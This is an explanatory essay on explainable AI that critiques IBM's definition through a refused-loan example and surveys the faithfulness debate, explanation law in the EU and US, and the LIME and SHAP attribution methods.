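# Explainable AI as IBM defines it, and its limits

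## What does IBM mean by explainable AI?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems in decisions about individuals, and often nobody involved can tell how a system reached a particular answer. The technology company IBM researches XAI and sells software for it. Its introductory article *What is explainable AI?* (2023, last updated in February 2026) defines explainable AI as a set of processes and methods with which people can "comprehend and trust the results and output created by machine learning algorithms".

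### A refused loan

A homeowner asks a bank for a line of credit against the value of the house. The bank takes 23 items, called features, from the applicant's credit report, including a general risk score, the number of accounts the applicant has paid on time and the average age of those accounts. It feeds these features into a model, a program that learned its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. The model returns one score for "good" and one for "bad". The "bad" score is higher, so the bank refuses the application.

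IBM built a public demonstration of this case using real records, which the credit-scoring company FICO had anonymised and released for a competition. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) describes the demonstration. The records cover 10,459 applications. Each is labelled "bad" if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind at some point in the first two years, and "good" if not.

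Training turns such files into a model. The researchers used a small neural network with ten units. Each unit multiplies every feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two output units combine the ten results into the two scores. The weights are random at first, so the scores are meaningless. A training program compares the scores with the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished network consists of 262 numbers and classifies about 72 per cent of unseen files correctly. One applicant whom it rated "bad" had a risk score of 65, 17 satisfactory accounts and an average account age of 52 months.

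Anyone can print out all 262 numbers, but none of them explains the output by itself. Every feature passes through all ten units, and each unit may push the two scores in different directions, so a single weight means little apart from the rest. People call such a model a black box because they can inspect the code and the numbers but still cannot follow how the input leads to the output. With patience, an analyst could work out a good deal about a network this small, but large language models have billions of such numbers. IBM says that even the engineers who create black-box models cannot explain exactly what happens inside them.

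### Users, comprehension and trust

The "human users" in IBM's definition are a mixed group. At a bank, the loan officer who reads a model's score and the developer who tests and repairs the model are clearly users. The applicant doesn't use the model, but IBM lists the possibility that people affected by a decision may be able to challenge it as an advantage of explanation, so the audience must include the applicant too.

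Under IBM's definition, these people should comprehend "results and output". The two nouns mean much the same thing, and in the loan case both refer to the refusal and the scores behind it. Read strictly, the definition requires only that the applicant understand what the model concluded and perhaps which facts it depended on. IBM clearly wants more, and in the rest of the article it also promises an account of the process. Soon after the definition, it laments that people struggle to "retrace how the algorithm came to a result", and it presents XAI as a way to trace every decision along the way. It also separates explainability from interpretability on the ground that explainability covers how the AI got to its result.

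ICX360, one of IBM's newer research tools, fits the narrower reading. It explains the text a language model produces by finding the parts of the prompt that most influenced it (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025). Because it explains outputs in terms of inputs, it leaves out mechanistic explanation, which describes a model's internal workings.

Trust fits IBM's definition less well than comprehension does. An explanation can by itself help people understand a result, but whether they should trust that result depends on the model. Suppose an explanation shows the applicant that the model counted a debt they repaid years ago. They now understand the refusal better and have good reason to trust it less. Taken literally, IBM's definition makes this explanation a partial failure, even though it did what the applicant needed. IBM does warn organisations against trusting AI blindly, but the definition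 doesn't include that qualification. Only experiments with users can show whether explanations help people judge when to trust a model.

### What IBM promises

The benefits IBM lists apply to the bank. Developers can check that the system works as they expect, the bank can meet regulatory standards, and the applicant can contest the refusal. IBM names bias by race, gender, age or location as a long-standing risk in training and recommends scanning deployed models for it. It also recommends watching for drift, the decline in a model's performance when incoming data no longer resemble its training data. It promises lenders a transparent approval process and quicker resolution of complaints. Throughout, IBM promises confidence in the model, both for the end user and for the organisation that wants to put it into production.

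IBM took the passage about working systems, regulation and challenges to decisions almost word for word from *Explainable AI*, a briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and credits the briefing in a footnote. IBM left out the briefing's next sentence, which lists privacy, intellectual property and the need for "checks to ensure the explanations provided are reliable" as difficulties. The omission matters most to the applicant, because an appeal based on a wrong explanation disputes something the model never did.

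IBM also sells AI software and consulting. Its article ends with links to its watsonx products and consulting services, and IBM has advertised watsonx.governance, its software for overseeing AI models, in the middle of the text. One of its five "considerations" for explainable AI is readiness to run on several kinds of cloud, which has no bearing on whether anyone understands an AI's decision. In VentureBeat's *IBM Research launches explainable AI toolkit*, the IBM Research fellow Saska Mojsilovic said that organisations will not deploy AI unless they really trust its decisions. This commercial interest may help explain why IBM's definition mentions trust, but it does not make IBM's promises false.

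### The three-part scheme

IBM divides explainable AI techniques into prediction accuracy, traceability and decision understanding. It says the first two address technological needs and the third addresses human needs.

IBM would establish prediction accuracy by running simulations and comparing the XAI output with the results in the training data. It names LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, as the most popular technique for this. But the bank does not need explanations to measure how often its model predicts repayment correctly. Training data are also a poor test of accuracy, because a model can memorise them. IBM's loan network correctly classified 73.9 per cent of its training files and 72.2 per cent of the files that the researchers had held back. The gap is small, but only the second figure is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on new applicants.

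In IBM's account, traceability comes from limiting how a model can reach decisions and narrowing its rules and features. For instance, the bank might allow its model six features instead of 23. IBM's own example, DeepLIFT, is quite different. It compares the activity of each neuron in a network with a reference level, so it needs a network that already exists, whereas the bank would restrict its model before training it.

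Decision understanding amounts to staff training. IBM observes that many people distrust AI but have to work with it, and it wants organisations to teach their teams how and why the system makes its decisions. This is the only part of the scheme that concerns people, and it does not cover the applicant.

IBM distinguishes explainable AI from responsible AI, its term for building fairness, explainability and accountability into the way an organisation uses AI. Responsible AI starts at the planning stage, whereas explainable AI is applied to results after the model has computed them. In the bank, deciding whether to use an applicant's postcode at all would fall under responsible AI, and the letter that follows a refusal would fall under explainable AI. The two overlap in IBM's own account, because IBM calls explainability a key requirement of responsible AI, and because restricting a model's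 rules, which IBM classes under traceability, is itself a planning decision.

### From DARPA to IBM's toolkit

Some of this vocabulary comes from the American military. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up an explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). It wanted models that were easier to explain and still predicted well, and it chose two kinds of test problem: picking out events of interest in multimedia data, and controlling autonomous systems in simulated missions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides on the programme (Gunning, 2017), lists six questions that a user has for such a system. They include four that a refused borrower might also ask: why it did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it fails and how to correct an error.

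*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA's public description of the programme, also includes the qualification "appropriately", which IBM's definition lacks. It states that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. IBM reproduces the whole sentence, including the words "future warfighters", in its advice to businesses. Gunning and colleagues' retrospective on the programme, like IBM's definition, omits "appropriately" and describes the goal as helping users to understand, trust and manage AI systems.

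IBM released AI Explainability 360, a collection of explanation software, on 8 August 2019, according to Computerworld (2019). An early version of the free, open-source toolkit had eight explanation methods and two measures of how good an explanation is. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, counted ten methods and reported that the independent LF AI & Data Foundation had adopted the project.

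Arya and colleagues, who built the toolkit, took a more modest position than the one in IBM's article. They argued that no single approach to explanation always works best, because different people need different things from an explanation. They therefore arranged the methods in a taxonomy, a short tree of questions that leads from a person's need to a suitable method. One question is whether the person wants a fixed explanation or one they can probe further; the toolkit had only fixed ones. Another is whether the data or the model needs explaining.

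Two further distinctions matter most for models. The first is between a local explanation, which covers one decision, such as this refusal, and a global explanation, which covers the behaviour of the whole model. The second is where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its steps, while a post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, usually because the model is a black box.

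One of the toolkit's methods used the FICO files to learn an inherently interpretable model that fits in one sentence. It predicts "bad" if the risk score is at most 75 and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the risk score is at most 72 and the applicant has more than 17. The homeowner with a score of 65 and 17 accounts can see without help that the model predicts "bad". The model is right about 70 per cent of the time on unseen files, slightly less often than the network.

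### Who wants which explanation

The applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what they can do about it, so they need a local explanation in terms of features. To explain the network's refusal, IBM's researchers used a method that looks for a small set of feature increases that would change "bad" to "good". The risk score would have had to rise from 65 to 81, the average account age from 52 to 66 months, and the number of satisfactory accounts from 17 to 21, all together. A counterfactual explanation like this one states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. It is correct about the model but not much help to the applicant, who cannot set their own risk score. The method also left the total number of accounts at 19, which is impossible with 21 satisfactory accounts.

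The loan officer also has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest using similar past applicants as the explanation. For the refused homeowner, the closest match among the applicants whom the network rated "bad" had a risk score of 73, 19 satisfactory accounts and an average account age of 53 months. The officer can compare the two files and judge whether the resemblance justifies the same treatment. A developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident in order to improve it.

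A regulator is concerned with whether the system as a whole obeys the law, not with this homeowner in particular. That takes a global explanation, and many local ones are a poor substitute. If the model marks down applicants from one district, the reasons behind each refusal, such as debts or new accounts, may look sensible, and the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. An accurate summary of how the model treats applicants in general can also leave one of them with no idea why the bank turned them down.

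### NIST's four principles

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to state what an explanation should achieve whoever receives it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed these requirements:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its "outputs and/or processes".
- **Meaningful:** the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
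- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how its process works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The bank's model learned from people with credit files, so it should return no score for a newcomer who has none.

Phillips and colleagues also define "output" and "process", which IBM leaves vague. The output of a loan system is its decision to approve or deny a loan. The process is the system's underlying procedures, design and workflow, including documentation and information about the data used in development. This definition is so broad that a bank could explain its process in NIST's sense by describing how it built and checked its model, without explaining the computation that led to a particular refusal.

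IBM's definition includes NIST's requirement that explanations be meaningful, which IBM calls comprehension, but nothing that corresponds to NIST's requirement of explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues point out that without this second requirement, an explanation could satisfy its audience and still misdescribe how the system produced its output. They distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which IBM puts first in its scheme. The bank's refusal letter could describe the model's calculation correctly or incorrectly, whether or not the model is right that this applicant will pay late.

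## Is explaining a result the same as explaining how it was reached?

Two IBM articles distinguish explainability from interpretability in opposite ways. *What is explainable AI?* defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and explainability as something more, an account of "how the AI arrived at the result". *What is AI interpretability?*, by IBM staff writers McGrath and Jonker, assigns a model's inner workings to interpretability and defines explainability as giving reasons for outputs, often after the model has made its prediction. A bank that promised explainable decisions would owe a homeowner it turned down an account of the calculation under the first definition, but only a list of reasons under the second.

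McGrath and Jonker soon expand interpretability to include everything they had assigned to explainability. They list LIME and SHAP, which produce reasons for predictions after the fact, as interpretability methods. They also borrow three types of interpretability from the Stanford researcher Nigam Shah: how a model reached its output, why it did so, and whatever presentation leads users to trust it.

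IBM cites no source for the definition of interpretability in its first article, but the wording suggests two. The phrase about the cause of a decision matches the definition Miller (2017) used in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation. Miller took it from Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, and he treated interpretability and explainability as the same thing. IBM's next sentence equates interpretability with people's success rate at predicting a model's outputs. This resembles the criterion in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), where Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo counted a method as interpretable if a user can correctly predict its results. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* quotes the two ideas side by side, so IBM may have found both there.

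Predicting a model's results and understanding what caused them are different abilities, though IBM treats them as one. A loan officer who has watched the bank's model for years may predict most of its refusals by looking at the files, without knowing what causes them. A homeowner who was refused a loan may learn that a risk score of 65 contributed to the refusal and still be unable to predict what the model would do with a neighbour's file.

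### Three questions about the refused loan

The vocabulary is unsettled, so it helps to be specific about the question. Someone might want to know whether the refusal was right, which inputs it depended on, and what computation produced it.

For the FICO files, "right" means only that the model's answer matches the label on the file. Researchers can check this without knowing anything else about the model, which is how IBM's team arrived at 72 per cent. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof found by an AI system without knowing how the system found it. The bank usually can't check whether an individual refusal was right, because the applicant never had a loan to repay. Even when a prediction is correct, the bank may have been wrong to use a particular fact about the applicant.

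Someone can find out which inputs mattered by changing the file and running the model again. The homeowner's result changes from "bad" to "good" if the risk score, the average account age and the number of satisfactory accounts all rise to the levels that IBM's method found. This is true whether or not the homeowner would have repaid, and anyone allowed to submit files can confirm it without looking inside the network.

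A technician who looks inside the model can write out the whole computation for this file: 250 multiplications, the sums, and the units that output zero. The list would be complete and accurate, but it would contain no evidence about whether the homeowner would pay late. It also wouldn't directly show what a higher risk score would have done, since the change might activate a unit that output zero for this file. The full set of weights determines that answer, but to get it the technician has to rerun the calculation with a different input, just as an outsider would.

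A bank can easily answer one of these questions when the applicant asked another. If it tells the homeowner, "Our model is 72 per cent accurate", the homeowner still doesn't know what the refusal depended on. Nor can the bank show that the risk score deserves so much weight just by saying, "Your risk score was too low."

### Two programs with the same answers

Someone who can only submit files and read the answers can learn a great deal about what an output depends on. They cannot learn which computation produced it. The one-sentence rule that IBM's toolkit learned from the FICO files, which uses only the risk score and the number of satisfactory accounts, is simple enough to show why. A programmer could write it in at least two ways:

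- **Program A** looks at the satisfactory accounts first. If there are 17 or fewer, it sets the limit at 75; otherwise it sets the limit at 72. It then returns "bad" if the risk score is no higher than the limit.
- **Program B** looks at the risk score first. At 72 or below it returns "bad" and stops, and above 75 it returns "good" and stops. Only for scores in between does it look at the accounts, and it returns "bad" if there are 17 or fewer.

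The two programs give the same answer for every possible file, but they process the homeowner's file differently. Program A reads the number of accounts, 17, picks the limit of 75 and compares it with the score of 65. Program B reads the score of 65 and stops without reading the number of accounts.

Suppose two models give the same answer for every possible file but compute it differently. An explanation method that only queries inputs and outputs gets the same answers from both models, so it must return the same explanation for both. (If the method picks its test files at random, its explanation may vary between runs, but that variation doesn't depend on which model it is querying.) If the explanation includes a claim on which the two computations differ, such as "the program read the number of accounts", the claim is false of one of them.

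The method can still show whether an answer depends on an input. With a risk score of 65, no number of satisfactory accounts would have changed either program's answer, even though Program A read the number of accounts.

A difference that never affects an answer hardly matters to the homeowner, but it matters more to the bank. If the credit bureau stops supplying the number of satisfactory accounts, Program A fails on every file, while Program B still works for everyone whose score is outside the narrow middle band. Also, for a real model with 23 features, nobody can submit every possible file. A tester knows only that two models agree on the files already tried, and the models may disagree on the next one. Someone who understands the computation has some basis for predicting what the models will do on untested files.

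Much research on explanations nonetheless assumes the opposite. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed how researchers test explanations of language-processing models and found that many of the tests rely on an unstated assumption. They call it the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is at fault if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Programs A and B are a counterexample, because a method that correctly reported that only Program A had read the accounts would fail such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to state the assumption explicitly, and left the debate about its validity for later work.

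### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the bank used Program B and wrote to the homeowner, "We refused your application because you have too few satisfactory accounts." The letter would be plausible, since lenders do care about satisfactory accounts. But it would be unfaithful, because the program never used the accounts and any number of them would have led to the same refusal.

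Some methods favour plausibility by design. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations written by people. Nothing guarantees that its text describes the model, however good the explanation sounds. The accounts that language models give of their own answers raise a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

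People cannot tell from reading an explanation more carefully whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its result. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness.

They also rule out testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it, though this test sounds more objective. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, yet the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached any answer. A bank might reasonably want such a system for its loan officers, but the highlights would not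 explain to the homeowner why the model's answer was "bad".

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find inputs for which it departs from what the model did. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular tasks or kinds of input. A bank might then show that its explanations are accurate for applicants close to the approval threshold and admit that they are poor for unusual applications.

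### How people explain decisions to each other

A full account of the computation would be a strange answer to the homeowner's "why?", and research on everyday explanation helps show why. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the second half unsaid. *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. The paper presents this as an opportunity for explainable AI, because one can answer a contrastive question completely by giving only the difference between the two cases, without knowing every cause of the event.

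The answer depends on the foil. If the homeowner means "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", the bank can describe the changes to the file that would have produced "good". If they mean "Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?", the bank has to compare the two files. If they mean "Why did you refuse me rather than offer me a smaller sum?", the model can't provide an answer because it returns scores only for "good" and "bad", so the bank will have to explain its own policy.

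According to Miller, people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead select a few causes in a biased way. They dislike purely statistical answers, so "most people with your score fall behind" will not satisfy the homeowner unless the bank explains what underlies the pattern. Explanation is also social, in that speakers fit it to what they think the listener already believes.

An explanation that gives only some of the reasons should still be faithful. A bank can mention three features out of 23 and be truthful about all three. But it can also choose the reasons that applicants are least likely to dispute, and an applicant who sees only those reasons cannot tell whether it did.

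### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

People's accounts of their own decisions are often unfaithful too. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested that position might have influenced them.

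Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described, and found that the two were often similar. They concluded that people asked for their reasons tend to rely on shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour, so their answers are right when those ideas happen to be right. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, people produce plausible explanations that are sometimes faithful. Choosing stockings is trivial, and a loan officer who works through written criteria may give a more accurate account. But an officer who says "I was worried about the debts" may be no more reliable on this point than the shoppers.

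Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, defend demanding the true causes of a decision from a model even though nobody can get them from a loan officer. They accept that judges may be unable to discover their own motives, and that appeal courts make do with the reasons a judge writes down. They explain this by the principle that "ought" implies "can", so the law should not require the impossible. If judges could report what really moved them, appeals would work much better. For some models such a report is possible, so Babic and Cohen think we should insist on it.

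The argument works well for the question of what a decision depended on. A bank can give its model the same file a thousand times, changing one number each time. It cannot do this with a loan officer, who remembers the earlier versions. A fault in the model also affects every applicant, whereas an officer's quirks affect only the files that officer handles. The argument applies less widely to the question of how the decision was computed. Babic and Cohen write that the human limitation does not exist for machine learning, but they mean models simple enough to follow. The developers of a large neural network can inspect every number in it and still be unable to state the reasons for its output, which leaves them closer to the judge's position than Babic and Cohen allow.

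### What the law requires

The leading case in the European Union began with a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator refused it to an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. CK asked how the agency had reached its score. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent showed that she had very good credit. This explanation did not match the result that led the operator to refuse her.

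The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that this amounts to a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The court said the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result. Its main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

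The court then ruled that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the company also cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complex. For credit profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that it may be enough to say how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. As Programs A and B show, this kind of counterfactual explanation can be accurate without revealing the computation. So the court's "procedure" cannot mean the computation as a technician would understand it. In practice, the ruling requires a truthful account of what the result depended on, in terms the applicant can use.

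An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted more disclosed, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the scores that the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give applicants a general right to such material. If a company believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the applicant may see. Austria's rule that normally denied applicants access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law. The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, while the Austrian court has to settle CK's own dispute, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated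 credit assessment* (2025).

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A credit agency cannot avoid it simply by leaving the final decision to someone else. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the court, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it.

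The EU's AI Act adds a separate right that applies even if a person took part in the decision. When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not describe the computation, but a bank would have to say, for instance, whether its loan officer could overrule the model. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

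It is less clear when borrowers can rely on Article 86. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. It also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers the Act's duties in general, including the duty to explain. A homeowner refused today by a private bank would then formally have a right to an explanation but probably no way to use it, and would do better to rely on the GDPR.

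Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. These requirements apply however complicated the lender's model is.

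The official commentary on Regulation B distinguishes between a reason and a full explanation. A lender that uses a scoring system must name factors the system actually scored, even if applicants will not see how those factors relate to creditworthiness. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write only "length of residence."

The commentary also allows several ways to choose the main reasons. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These comparison groups are different foils in Miller's sense, and they can yield different reasons for the same refusal. The lender could lawfully give the homeowner either set of reasons.

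### Babic and Cohen's objection

Babic and Cohen think that lawmakers who require explanations of black-box models will often get something worthless. They criticize methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction with a simpler model that approximates the black box near one case. They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the admission test. The school explains its decisions with a straight line that roughly follows the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line fits well near the middle. At an LSAT score of 175, however, it implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4, so an applicant who trusted the explanation would aim too low.

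If the school fits a new line for each applicant, the line that accounts for one student's rejection would have admitted someone else whom the network also rejected. Babic and Cohen compare the method to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge denied parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of one as the reason. The clerk might just as well have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They prefer models that people can follow directly, but they oppose requiring these everywhere because some would be less accurate. They tentatively support banning opaque models in certain cases that involve democratic freedoms or procedural justice.

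The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, argues that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which need not be its actual cause. A bank that refuses a loan could cite a low credit score or a low income, as long as the reason is true and acceptable. Babic and Cohen answer that the applicant wants to know what to change, which only the actual reasons can show. They add that acceptable reasons can hide discrimination. A judge might cite a lack of remorse whenever sentencing a Black defendant but never when sentencing a white one, and each sentence would look justified by itself. Babic and Cohen have the better argument, and the law largely supports them, since both the Court of Justice and Regulation B require an account of what the decision-maker actually applied.

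Babic and Cohen's objection is weaker against explanations that do not rely on an approximation. When IBM's researchers told the homeowner which three increases would have turned "bad" into "good", they were reporting an answer from the network itself. That statement is true of the model, although it leaves out the computation, and other changes might have worked as well. Babic and Cohen limit their criticism to LIME and similar methods, and the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested for credit profiles need not rely on such a method. A regulator could require the bank to run the altered file through its actual model before sending the letter.

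## How do the standard methods explain a single decision?

LIME and SHAP, which Babic and Cohen criticised, first change the applicant's file many times and record how the score responds. Anyone allowed to use the bank's model could do this. The methods then use the recorded scores to calculate a number for each feature, and researchers call this list a feature attribution. Other methods trace contributions backwards through a neural network, search for a change that would reverse the decision, or look up similar past cases.

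### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works with any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. It treats an input as a row of switches. In a text, each switch turns one word on or off, and in an image, one patch of similar pixels. For a loan file, "on" can mean the homeowner's own value for a feature and "off" a substitute, such as the average. LIME then explains the refusal in four steps:

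1. It turns off switches at random to make several thousand altered files.
2. It runs the bank's model on each of them and records the score.
3. It gives each altered file a weight, which is larger the closer the file is to the homeowner's real one.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted scores. The formula is a sum with one number for each switch that is on, and those numbers are the explanation.

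Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for the best simple model:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the homeowner's file, $f$ is the bank's model and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. For the simple sum, the mismatch is

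$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered file, $z'$ is its row of switches and $D$ is its distance from the real file. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ features in the formula, so that a person can take it in.

The user of LIME has to choose the distance, the width, the limit $K$ and the substitute values, and none of them has a correct setting. If the neighbourhood is narrow, the formula describes only files almost identical to the homeowner's, but if it is wide, it averages over applicants who have little in common with the homeowner. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling adds further uncertainty. Two runs on the same file can therefore give somewhat different numbers.

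The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how long the model takes to answer for each altered file and how many there are. With 5,000 samples, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

LIME cannot explain some behaviour, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Turning patches of a photograph on and off cannot reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone is everywhere in the image. Also, if the model's score curves sharply even close to the homeowner's file, no simple sum will match it well.

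### Shapley values and SHAP

A smaller model could use only an applicant's income and debt to return a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The invented numbers below are the expected scores for our homeowner, depending on how much of the file we have revealed.

| What is known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.20 |

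The homeowner's score is 0.20, which is 0.30 below the starting point. How much of that drop is due to income and how much to debt depends on the order in which we reveal them. If income comes first, it raises the score by 0.10, and debt then lowers it by 0.40. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 0.20, and income then lowers it by another 0.10.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Income's value is (0.10 − 0.10) / 2 = 0, and debt's is (−0.40 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.30. The two values add up to the whole change from 0.50 to 0.20.

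Income raises the expected score by 0.10 if revealed first and lowers it by 0.10 if revealed second, so the two effects cancel and income receives 0. A bank would still be wrong to tell the homeowner "your income made no difference", because once the debt is known, learning the income lowers the expected score from 0.30 to 0.20. A model could behave like this if, in its training data, people with large debts fell behind more often when their incomes were high.

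For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features revealed before feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the expected score once we know the features in $S$. The term in brackets is the change in the expected score when feature $i$ is revealed after those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, this share is always one half.

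The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to build an explanation method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that, among all methods that explain a score as a starting value plus a contribution from each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. Local accuracy requires the starting value and the contributions to add up to the model's output, as 0.50 + 0 − 0.30 adds up to 0.20. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to have a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's contribution does not fall.

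The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for anyone who wants all three properties, but it does not show that a refused applicant wants them. Our homeowner might learn more from seeing the two opposite effects of income than from seeing their average.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values when it uses a particular set of weights instead of its usual closeness weights. The four scores above show how much the weights matter. If "unknown" counts as "switched off" and each feature switched off halves a file's weight, LIME's formula gives income −0.03 and debt −0.33. If all four cases count equally, it gives 0 and −0.30, the same as the Shapley values. As the neighbourhood shrinks around the real file, the numbers approach −0.10 and −0.40. So income either counts slightly against the homeowner or doesn't count at all, depending on a setting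 that the homeowner never sees. McGrath and Jonker warn in general terms that different methods can give different explanations of the same model.

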